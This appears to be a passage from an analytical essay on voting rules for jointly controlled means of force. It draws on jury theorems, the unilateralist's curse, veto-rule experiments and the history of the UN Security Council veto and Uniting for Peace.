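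If 1% of reports are true, Dewan's formula gives an 88% probability that the threat is real when four of the five owners vote yes and one votes no. When all five vote yes, the probability is only 37.5%, because the shared fault is then a likely explanation for their agreement. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote if the chance of such a fault exceeds 0.08%.

The owners would be unwise to copy the Sanhedrin and refuse to act on unanimous votes, because an unmistakable attack would also convince everyone, and a bloc could evade the rule by telling one of its members to vote no. Giving the owners separate sensors would be more useful, or at least having them record their judgements before they hear from each other. The Sanhedrin had its junior judges vote first so that they could not defer to the senior ones. An owner that votes on someone else's data adds little accuracy,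 although it may still protect the group against misuse.

### Members who act in bad faith

So far the owners have made only honest mistakes. Suppose now that b of the members would vote for a wrongful action, for instance to destroy a rival's harmless factory, and that c of them would refuse even a justified one. To keep the b members from acting on their own, the threshold must be at least b + 1. To let the other members act without the c obstructors, it must be at most n − c. So

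b + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − c,

which is possible only if n is at least b + c + 1.

In a group of five, requiring all members to agree withstands four aggressors but no obstructors. Requiring only one member's agreement reverses those numbers, and a bare majority of three withstands two of each. A bare majority is the safest choice when owners distrust some members but don't know whether they would attack or obstruct. To withstand f members who might do either, a group needs at least 2f + 1 members.

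These limits can override the threshold calculated from honest errors. If a missed threat is 1,000 times worse than a false activation, the best threshold for the five owners is two. But if A and B might conspire to misuse the system, the threshold has to be at least three.

The limits guarantee only that the remaining members can block or approve an action if they all judge it correctly. Since honest members also make mistakes, even one member acting in bad faith does considerable damage.

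| Votes needed, of 5 | False reports acted on, if one owner always approves | Real threats missed, if one owner always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 100% |

If four of five owners must agree, one member who obstructs raises the share of missed threats from 8% to 34%, because all the other owners must then agree. Under a bare majority of three, the share rises from just under 1% to about 5%. Owners who expect one member to obstruct may therefore want to set the threshold below the upper limit.

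The limits also help explain why no voting threshold could have settled the dispute of 1946. In the worst case for the Soviet Union, nine of the eleven members of the Security Council would have voted against it, so only a threshold of ten or eleven would have protected it. The United States had to expect the Soviet Union and Poland to obstruct any penalty against the Soviets, so it needed a threshold of nine or lower. Whenever a whole group splits into two camps, and each expects all the other's members to oppose it, b + c equals n and no threshold satisfies both.

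### When any one member can act

A threshold of one, which lets any member act alone, is dangerous even if everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The more countries have the means to do this, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the benefits. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

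In one model, N members each estimate the value of an action, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. A member acts if its own estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative and each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one member acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single member would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four members who can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

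The same formula gives the first row of the five owners' table. It also applies to a proposal that Baruch's staff considered in 1946, to treat the seizure of an atomic plant as an armed attack to which any state could respond. If eleven states had each misjudged 10% of false reports, at least one state would have wrongly seen grounds for war in 69% of them.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto for every member produces the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

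Members can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. Those who can't communicate can require a higher estimate of the action's value before they act. In one version of the model, each member should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. A member calculates this threshold by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. Members can also put the action to a majority vote. In a simulation with five members, voting did almost as well as knowing the true value.

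A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, stresses a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support the advice to conform, since many advances came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection has force for publishing and research, where others can often correct a mistake, but much less for a strike that nobody can undo.

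### How strategic voting can undermine unanimity

If members vote according to their own reading of the evidence, unanimity appears to be the safest rule against false activation, since in the table it lets through only one false report in 100,000. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that jurors who must be unanimous may have good reason not to vote this way, and that unanimity can then lead to a high rate of wrongful convictions as well as wrongful acquittals.

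Suppose E thinks the report is false. Under unanimity, E's vote matters only if A, B, C and D all approve, since otherwise the strike fails. But if four equally competent owners have all judged the threat to be real, E is probably mistaken and should therefore approve. The other owners can reason in the same way, so approvals become less informative and E has less reason to trust them. In equilibrium, owners with contrary evidence approve just often enough that each is indifferent between approving and refusing.

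For the five owners, this means that an owner who doubts the report approves it about half the time, if the threat is as likely to be real as not and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Under unanimity, the group then acts on 5% of false reports, far more than 0.001% and more than the 0.86% under a bare majority. It still misses 23% of real threats. Adding members does not help, since the rate of false activation rises to about 7.5% with twenty.

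The size of strategic voting's effect depends on how plausible the threat is initially. If only 1% of reports are true and acting on a false report is as bad as missing a real threat, a doubtful owner approves only about 7% of the time. The group then acts on about 0.013% of false reports, which is still much safer than a bare majority. Strategic voting does the most harm when members already consider the threat likely or are very afraid of missing it.

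Sah and Stiglitz had also considered strategic members and concluded that they would follow their own evidence. But they compared this only with voting against the evidence, not with always approving. Their formula still solves the problem, because at the threshold it gives, a member whose vote decides the outcome does best by following its own evidence. For example, with three votes needed and an even chance of a threat, E's vote matters only when the others are split two to two, and that split gives E no reason to ignore its own reading. Unanimity does give members a reason to ignore their evidence when it is stricter than the odds and the costs justify.

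Jurors also talk to each other before they vote, as allies do. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the model. It identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. This defence is weaker for governments, which often withhold intelligence to protect their sources and may have different interests. If E can't see the evidence that persuaded A, it still has to guess how reliable A's vote is.

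### A majority vote with a separate veto

Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts must either approve the action or block it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose letting each member vote yes, no or veto. The group acts if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. E can then register a doubt by voting no, and keep the veto for when E has decisive evidence or a vital interest at stake.

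The economists assume that some members want whatever is best for the group, while others always oppose the action for private reasons and so veto it. Members of the first kind can ignore the possibility of a veto when they decide how to vote, because their votes make no difference if anyone vetoes. They therefore vote as they would if everyone shared their aim. The economists prove that, whatever the quality of the evidence, the rule does at least as well as both unanimity and majority rule, and better than at least one of them. The rule can require more than a simple majority. For example, the five owners could require four yes votes and no vetoes.

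*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton et al., 2016) tested the idea on students in Bonn in 2012, in 48 sessions of 18 students each. In every round, a computer picked a blue or a red jar at random and privately showed each student one ball from it. Groups of nine then voted on the jar's colour. Choosing blue stood for taking action, and choosing red for leaving things as they were. Students could not talk to each other, and each earned more if the group was right. Each session lasted 50 rounds, and the results below come from the last 25, after the students had time to learn.

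In the first version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the second, the blue jar had 99% blue balls and the red jar only 30% red ones, so a single red ball was such strong evidence for the red jar that the group should have chosen red even if the other eight balls were blue. This is like one owner having clear proof that the supposed missile site is a satellite station.

| Rule | Wrong decisions, balls equally informative | Wrong decisions, one red ball decisive |
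|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

The veto rule did about as well as the better of the other two rules in both versions. In the second, it did slightly worse than unanimity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Owners who don't know whether their evidence will be spread evenly or held by one member therefore have a good reason to prefer the veto rule.

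The experiment supports only part of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument. Under unanimity, in the first version, students who had seen a red ball voted against their own evidence, for blue, 53% of the time. The theory predicted 77%. Because more students blocked blue than expected, the groups hardly ever chose it when most of the balls were red. Nearly all their mistakes were failures to act, in which they did not choose blue when they should have. With five blue balls and four red ones, they made the right choice only 4% of the time.

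The names of the options also mattered. In another set of sessions, the economists kept the veto rule but called the ordinary no vote "abstain" and the veto "red". In the first version of the game, wrong decisions rose to 36.3%, almost as many as under unanimity. Students who had seen a red ball used the veto 28% of the time, up from 2%. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced diplomats would make this mistake, but a treaty should still make it easy to vote no without blocking the decision.

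The theory also allows a second outcome, in which nobody uses the ordinary no vote and the veto rule works exactly like unanimity. The economists consider this outcome unstable, and the students did not settle on it, but diplomats who are used to blocking whatever they dislike might.

The proof assumes that members receive independent evidence and do not communicate before voting, so its result, like the original table, is less reliable when members share sensors. It also leaves out bargaining, in which a state might threaten a veto to win a concession on something else. None of the students could do this. The model also does not cover whether outvoted states comply with a decision, which the economists Maggi and Morelli have studied.

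The most important assumption Bouton and colleagues make is that the group should act only if no member is worse off, so they count it as a success when a member with private objections blocks the action. That standard suits owners who joined on condition that nobody could use the system against them, but not a defence against a threat to everyone, where a veto cast for private reasons leaves all the other members in danger.

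## The veto in the Security Council

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed at Yalta in February 1945 on the veto rule that Gromyko defended in 1946. The Security Council has voted under it ever since, and the Council's record provides much of the evidence on how a veto works in a body that can authorise force.

### The bargain of 1945

The League of Nations, which the UN replaced, had given every member of its council a veto, and this led to gridlock. The great powers and several other countries wanted to keep a veto only for the permanent members of the new council. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a non-profit that monitors the council, gives two reasons for this exception. The League had faltered without the United States, so the UN's founders wanted to give the strongest states a stake in the new organisation. States also accepted that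 a great power should be able to block enforcement that might involve its own forces, the condition the United States insisted on.

Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter in the spring of 1945. Some thought it violated sovereign equality, or warned that a fixed list of permanent members would not adapt as power shifted. Many also wanted to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto, so that no permanent member could stop the council from investigating a dispute or recommending terms. Australia proposed this exemption and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

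The four sponsoring governments (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) replied that even an inquiry could start a chain of events ending in enforcement. They would not accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Their argument also counts against setting a lower threshold for inspections than for strikes, much as the test-ban treaty sets a lower threshold for inspections than for penalties. It has some force, since a finding can have consequences that nobody voted for. But a power that had allowed an inquiry could still have vetoed the enforcement, so the argument shows only that a late veto may be more awkward than an early one.

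Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told opponents of the veto that they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but would also have to say "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up a copy of the draft. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations, so the delegates had reason to take a senator's threat seriously.

### How Article 27 works

Article 27 of the Charter requires a draft to win nine votes from the council's fifteen members. An abstention therefore does as much as a vote against to keep a draft from reaching nine, and any seven members can block a draft together. The five permanent members need at least four others to pass anything. A draft can pass with six elected members opposed, but a single permanent member can block it by voting against it.

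The veto does not apply to procedural matters, which include the agenda. Before the vote of 17 September 2026 on the Iran sanctions panel, Russia objected to holding the discussion, arguing that the council had finished with the subject, Anadolu reported. The meeting went ahead, and Russia and China could stop the draft only when it came to a vote.

The Charter does not define "procedural". In 1945 the sponsoring governments declared that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto treating a proposal as procedural, and then veto the proposal itself. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the "double veto". The Soviet Union used it in 1948 to prevent an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. When it tried again in 1959, over a subcommittee on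 Laos, the council's president ruled that the matter was procedural and the subcommittee went ahead. Joint owners who use different rules for different decisions will face the same problem, and need to settle in advance who decides which rule applies.

In practice the council has treated a permanent member's abstention as consent to let the others decide, although the requirement of "the concurring votes of the permanent members" literally means that all five must vote yes on matters of substance. The International Court of Justice endorsed the council's reading in 1971. The council also acted on Korea in 1950 while the Soviet Union was absent. A permanent member can therefore support a draft, block it or do neither, which are the three options in the voting rule that Bouton and colleagues tested. China has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone.

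A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed.

The last part of Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement. The rule does not cover coercive measures, so a permanent member can always veto sanctions or force against itself. States obeyed the clause at first. Security Council Report lists eight such abstentions between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. It also cites a scholar's count of 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. In June 1960 Argentina gave the clause as its reason for not voting on Israel's removal of Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, but hardly any state has recused itself since.

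Russia vetoed drafts about its own actions in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. In 2014, no council member raised the duty to abstain. The other permanent members may have kept quiet so that nobody would question their votes in their own disputes. More states now demand compliance. Nine speakers from outside the council did so in a November 2025 debate on its working methods, but no council member joined them. The clause is hard to apply because members can dispute what makes a state a "party to a dispute", and because drafters often leave it unclear whether a text concerns peaceful settlement or coercion. Sponsors could solve the second problem by naming the relevant chapter of the Charter in the draft. The first is harder to solve because the state with the most reason to deny being a party also has a vote.

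### Who has used the veto, and on what

The table adds the three vetoes cast in September and October 2026 to the count in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to April 2026. SCProcedure is a website that updates a standard handbook on the council. The table omits two vetoes on candidates for Secretary-General because no official record identifies who cast them.

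| Permanent member | All vetoes | On admitting states to the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 |

These 323 vetoes blocked 267 proposals, since two or three members often veto the same text.

States use the veto when they expect to be outvoted. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, the Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, on a draft about withdrawing foreign troops from Lebanon and Syria. It vetoed frequently for the next two decades, while the United States, which usually had a majority behind it, never needed to. After decolonisation changed the UN's membership, the United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970 and 66 more by the end of 1989. Britain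 and France last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

Permanent members vetoed only ten drafts in the 1990s, fewer than in any other decade. They blocked 30 between 1990 and 2014, then 37 in the following ten years. The seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986. China has not vetoed alone since 1999. The UN's list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, shows 16 Chinese vetoes between 2007 and 2024, all cast together with Russia, and the two countries have cast two more together in 2026.

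*Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) breaks down the vetoes since 2000 by subject. Up to September 2025, 19 of the blocked drafts concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and the United States vetoed 17 of them. Another 18 concerned Syria, and Russia vetoed all of them, ten together with China. These two subjects account for almost two thirds of the blocked drafts.

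In February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American resolution on Ukraine. That June and September the United States vetoed drafts on the war in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported, as SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records. On 7 April 2026 Russia and China blocked a draft that demanded an end to Iranian attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and encouraged states to coordinate naval escorts. Eleven members voted for it. According to UN News' *Security Council* (2026), Russia objected that the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

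The most recent case, on 30 October 2026, concerned the UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, whose mandate was about to expire. In *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, Lederer (2026) reported that an American draft would have replaced the mission with a political one after 30 April 2027 and endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, got three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions, so it failed without a veto. The mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

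A veto in the Security Council usually preserves the existing situation. But a mandate with an expiry date ends unless it is renewed, so a member with a veto can end it by blocking the renewal. If a shared warning system needed regular renewal, any owner with a veto could switch it off in the same way.

### What the count leaves out

Diplomats often drop or weaken a draft resolution because they expect a permanent member to veto it. Security Council Report calls this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto and names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action. In 1999 NATO's members feared that Russia, and possibly China, would veto military action over Kosovo, so NATO went to war without asking the council for authorisation, and no veto was recorded.

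Nobody knows how many hidden vetoes there have been. Sponsors usually circulate a draft officially only when they expect it to pass, so most abandoned texts leave no public record. A permanent member can also deny having made a threat. Security Council Report suggests that an independent institute keep a register of hidden vetoes, based on regular interviews with council members.

Committee business can also stop without a vote. Council members negotiate who will chair the sanctions committees, and all five permanent members have to agree. In 2026 a dispute over sanctions on Iran held up these appointments for a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

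Some proposals fail because too few members support them. In April 2024 an American and Japanese draft on weapons in outer space received thirteen votes, but Russia vetoed it. A month later Russia's own draft received seven votes for and seven against, as SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) shows. The United States voted against it, but this did not count as a veto because the draft was two votes short of adoption.

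The rise in vetoes since 2000 may exaggerate the rise in obstruction. Sievers and Daws observe that some members have become less willing to hide the council's divisions. If sponsors now force a vote on drafts they would once have withdrawn, the count includes vetoes that used to be hidden. Russia argues that its opponents stage such votes to make it look bad. This may be true of some drafts, but it does not explain why the drafts keep winning the support of eleven or more members.

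### The armed force that the council never got

The founders intended the council to have forces at its disposal. In Article 43 of the Charter, all UN members agreed to provide troops, facilities and rights of passage when the council called for them, under agreements that they would negotiate as soon as possible. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, was to plan for and direct these forces. If members had concluded these agreements, the council would have controlled a jointly owned capability in the full sense.

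The committee was working on the agreements while Baruch was negotiating over atomic energy. The documents listed in the US State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* include notes of a meeting between Baruch's delegation and the American officers on the committee in August 1946. In April 1947 the committee submitted a report with 41 articles, of which the five powers had agreed on only 25. They disagreed on several points:

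- The United States wanted by far the largest force, with about 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft. The Soviet Union thought 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft would be enough.
- The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equal land, sea and air forces. The other four wanted contributions of comparable overall value, so that one country could send mostly ships and aircraft and another mostly soldiers.
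- The Soviet Union wanted each contingent to stay in its own country until the council called on it. The others wanted to be able to keep contingents at their bases abroad.
- The Soviet Union rejected a general obligation to provide bases, which it saw as a threat to sovereignty.
- The Soviet Union wanted all forces to go home within 30 to 90 days of completing their task, while the others wanted more flexibility.

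The Soviet Union's caution about these forces made sense even though it could have vetoed any use of them, because a veto can also block a decision to stop. If the council had sent an American-led force to a country near the Soviet border, the United States could later have vetoed an order to bring it home. A fixed deadline for withdrawal would have prevented this. Equal contributions would have kept the United States from supplying most of the aircraft and ships, but they would also have limited each service to what the weakest of the five permanent members could provide.

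In the summer of 1948 the committee told the council that it could make no further progress. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. When the council wants force used, it votes to authorise willing states to act or borrows peacekeepers from governments, and the weapons stay in those governments' custody.

Under Article 44 of the UN Charter, before the Security Council calls on a state outside it to provide troops, it must invite that state to take part in decisions about how to use them. A state that risks its soldiers would therefore get a say without a permanent seat.

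### Great-power peace or paralysis

Without the veto, the council could have ordered measures against the Soviet Union over Hungary in 1956, or against the United States over Panama in 1989. Governments would probably have either ignored such an order, discrediting the council, or tried to enforce it, risking nuclear war in the Soviet case. Defenders of the veto argue that it spares the UN this choice. They also argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN. Germany, Japan and Italy left the League of Nations, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, whereas no permanent member has left the UN.

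The first argument is strong because, as Acheson argued in 1946, no voting rule can make states fight a great power. The second is plausible but harder to test, because permanent members have other reasons to stay, and nuclear weapons have also deterred them from fighting one another.

However, both arguments justify a narrower veto than the permanent members have. They support a veto over enforcement against a great power or with its troops, but not over applications for UN membership, such as those of Ireland and Japan, which the Soviet Union once vetoed. They also don't clearly support a veto to protect friendly governments. Of the drafts blocked between 2000 and September 2025, four were about Ukraine and one was about Georgia, where Russia was in conflict with a neighbour, but far more protected Israel or the Syrian government. Russia had already vetoed four drafts on Syria before it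 deployed forces there in 2015, after which such drafts could affect its own operations.

Critics of the veto point to its consequences in Syria, where the war had killed more than 250,000 people by its fifth year. No one knows how many of them a different voting rule would have saved, because governments would still have had to carry out whatever the council adopted. The veto has sometimes delayed and narrowed the council's response without preventing it. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s and 1970s, but the council still imposed an arms embargo in 1966 and comprehensive sanctions in 1968. The council also imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, although Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

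The damage a veto does also depends on whether states can act without the council. NATO could bomb Yugoslavia without authorisation because its members owned the aircraft. If a group jointly owned the only means of stopping a threat, and no member could operate it alone, a veto would leave the others with no alternative.

### Debates and pledges of restraint

Abolishing the veto would require the consent of all five states that hold it, so reformers have tried to make it politically harder to use. General Assembly resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein and other states initiated, passed by consensus on 26 April 2022. The Assembly must now debate the situation within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already discussing it in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself, though every such state has so far chosen to speak.

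Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored the resolution two months after Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed a draft deploring the invasion. They gave up little by doing so, because Britain and France had not cast a veto for more than 32 years, and the Assembly already debated Israel, the subject of most American vetoes, in a dedicated special session.

The Assembly has reliably held the debates. It discussed the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, the last day allowed. Its president, Khalilur Rahman, said at the debate that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to UN News' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The debate on Western Sahara began on 10 November and had so many speakers that the Assembly scheduled a third day for 23 November, according to *La Asamblea General de la ONU reanuda mañana el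 debate* (2026) by the campaign site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental.

There is no sign that the prospect of a debate deters vetoes. In the 41 months after the resolution passed, permanent members blocked 17 drafts, up from eight in the 41 months before. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, and there might have been even more vetoes without the resolution. But a government willing to vote alone against fourteen others has already accepted most of the embarrassment a debate could add. The procedure's clearer benefit is that all UN members hear the reasons for a veto and can answer them. Denmark also credited the elected members' joint pressure with helping to revive cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022, after a Russian veto.

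Two sets of pledges deal with mass atrocities. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in such cases, and 107 states have supported the proposal. A code of conduct drawn up the same year by a group of smaller states has 130 supporters. It commits them, whenever they sit on the council as permanent or elected members, not to vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Covering elected members makes sense because seven of them together can also block a draft. Britain insisted on the word "credible", perhaps to guard against drafts that used atrocities as a pretext, but the word also lets each state judge whether its pledge applies.

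France and Britain are the only permanent members to have endorsed the code, and France is the only one to support its joint initiative with Mexico. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast all 91 vetoes since 1990, have joined neither, so the pledges have not bound any state that was using the veto.

Some lawyers argue that international law already forbids vetoes that shield atrocities, and Slovenia's president has urged the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for its opinion. Other lawyers doubt that members have a duty to withhold such vetoes. Even if the court found that they do, someone would still have to decide when the duty applied. France has considered letting the Secretary-General refer atrocities to the council, either on their own initiative or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or fifty states. This would take the decision away from the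 member with an interest in the case. But the permanent members would have to accept this first, and in 2005 China, Russia and the United States reportedly got even a call for restraint in using the veto removed from a declaration by world leaders.

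## Majority and weighted voting

In the summer of 1950, the Security Council's majority was able to back military intervention in Korea because the Soviet delegate was not there to veto it. The Soviet Union was boycotting the council because Chiang Kai-shek's government still held China's seat, although the Communists had won on the mainland the year before.

### Korea in 1950

North Korean forces crossed into South Korea on 25 June 1950. The UN Security Council met the same day, found a breach of the peace and called on them to withdraw. It adopted two more resolutions by 7 July, and the three together authorized the United States to lead a military response, according to *Origin of Uniting for Peace* (2024) in the United Nations University's Assembly for Peace Handbook. Johnson (2014) explains in *Uniting for Peace* that the Soviet government had assumed the council could decide nothing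 of substance without every permanent member present. When the Soviet government saw its mistake, it sent its delegate back to veto further resolutions on Korea.

With the Soviet Union absent, a resolution needed seven votes from the ten remaining members. The other four permanent members still had vetoes, but none of them used one to protect North Korea. Majority rule stops any single owner from blocking a decision, but among the five owners it also exposes D and E to a bloc of A, B and C. If A, B and C agree to vote as one and settle their common position by a majority among themselves, two of them can decide for all five. As long as the bloc holds, the votes of D and E cannot change any result. Only a threshold larger than the bloc prevents this, but a higher threshold also makes decisions easier to block.

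Even in Korea, each government chose whether to send troops. The UN Security Council had no army of its own, so its majority voted only to recommend that members help South Korea.

### What a majority in the General Assembly can do

After the Soviet delegate returned, Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, proposed sending questions blocked in the council to the General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly adopted this plan, the Uniting for Peace resolution, on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions.

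The UN's Uniting for Peace resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine council members (originally seven) or a majority of all UN members can then call an emergency session of the General Assembly within 24 hours. The council's vote to call the session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. At the session, the Assembly can recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. These measures can include armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

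The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) stresses that the resolution gave the Assembly a procedure but no new powers. States can ignore the Assembly's recommendations, and only the Security Council can order them to take coercive measures. Someone also has to request a session, so the procedure isn't an automatic trigger, and nobody requested one over Kosovo in 1999 or Iraq in 2003.

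The UN General Assembly held its first two emergency special sessions in 1956, with very different results. The first called on Britain, France and Israel to withdraw from Egypt and created the first UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew under heavy American pressure. The second condemned the Soviet intervention in Hungary and demanded that Soviet troops leave, but they stayed. The Assembly had a majority in both cases, but a great power with influence over the invaders helped carry out its demands only in Egypt. The peacekeepers also depended on consent. In 1962 the International Court of Justice accepted that the Assembly could organise such operations at the request, or with the agreement, of the states concerned.

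The United States designed the UN's Uniting for Peace resolution to get round Soviet vetoes, but could not keep control of it. Johnson counted ten cases up to 2014 in which states invoked the resolution after a veto. The Soviet Union had cast the veto in five of them, and the United States, Britain and France, alone or together, in the other five. Joint owners who expect to command a majority may later lose it to their rivals.

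The procedure's limits were clear again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a draft Security Council resolution deploring the invasion. On 27 February the council voted 11 to 1 to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022). Russia cast the only vote against but could not block the session. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw immediately, but Russia did not withdraw.

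The Assembly has adopted nine more resolutions in the same session, which remains open, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *11th Emergency Special Session* (2024). One suspended Russia from the UN's Human Rights Council, which did not require Russia's cooperation because the Assembly decides who sits there. Another recommended an international register of war damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, then set up. The International Court of Justice also took note of the Assembly's first resolution when it ordered provisional measures against Russia in March 2022. A recommendation can therefore help other bodies act, even if the state it addresses ignores it.

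Support has also varied. A text similar to the first won 141 votes in February 2023, but two years later a Ukrainian and European draft passed by only 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions. The United States, which had begun its own talks with Moscow, voted against it alongside Russia. In February 2026 the Assembly demanded an immediate ceasefire by 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions, according to *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026). The texts differed, so the totals do not purely measure opinion, but a majority that depends on a leading member's current foreign policy is a weak basis for a long commitment.

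### A model of voting without enforcement

When nobody can force outvoted members to comply, majority rule works only if they choose to. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) worked out when governments would comply.

In this model, N members repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, such as going to war or adopting a common currency. The action works only if every member takes part, and each member then receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a supporter θL, which is less than B, and an opponent θH, which is more than B. A supporter therefore gains B − θL and an opponent loses θH − B. Each member knows only its own cost, so the group needs a vote to find out how many support the action.

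If someone could enforce the result, the group should act whenever the supporters together gain at least as much as the opponents lose. With q supporters, this means q(B − θL) ≥ (N − q)(θH − B). Solving for q gives the ideal threshold, or quota:

q* = ⌈N(θH − B)/(θH − θL)⌉

The brackets mean the result is rounded up to a whole number. For the five owners, let B = 1 and θL = 0.5, so each supporter gains 0.5.

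| Cost to an opponent, θH | Before rounding | Ideal quota | Group's net gain with exactly that many supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.43 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 0 |

When θH is 1.2, two supporters gain a total of 1 and three opponents lose a total of 0.6, so two votes are enough. When θH is 3, four supporters gain a total of 2 and the single opponent loses 2, so the group breaks even and requiring four votes is no better than requiring all five.

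A quota of two is hard to use, because two owners could approve an action and two others could then reverse it. Maggi and Morelli therefore leave quotas of half or less out of their main analysis and suggest a simple majority instead, which here means three votes.

Maggi and Morelli's formula applies to members who know what they want but disagree, while Sah and Stiglitz's applies to members who want the same thing but may misread the evidence. Owners voting on a strike will usually face both problems, and neither formula covers the two together.

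### When outvoted members comply

Without enforcement, an outvoted member can save θH − B by refusing to take part. In the model, the others respond by ending cooperation for good. Maggi and Morelli suggest that they could expel the defector instead, which would be just as bad for it and more believable, since the rest could carry on. An outvoted member complies if

θH − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(q).

U(q) is a member's average gain per decision when q votes are needed. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much members value a gain at the next decision compared with the same gain now. It is low if governments are impatient or likely to fall, or if the group rarely decides anything.

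Suppose each of the five owners supports half of all proposals, independently of the others, and θH is 1.2. If three votes are needed, an owner gains 0.14 per decision on average and can avoid a loss of 0.2 by defying an unwelcome vote. Majority rule then holds if δ, the weight owners give to the future, is at least 0.59. If δ is lower, some outvoted owner will refuse to take part and the action will fail.

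Unanimity avoids this problem because no member has to act against its own interest. It forgoes many worthwhile actions, but below the critical value of δ it is the best rule that members will follow. A supermajority does not work as a compromise, because raising the threshold from three votes to four halves the average gain from cooperation while leaving the saving from defiance at 0.2. An outvoted member therefore has even less reason to comply.

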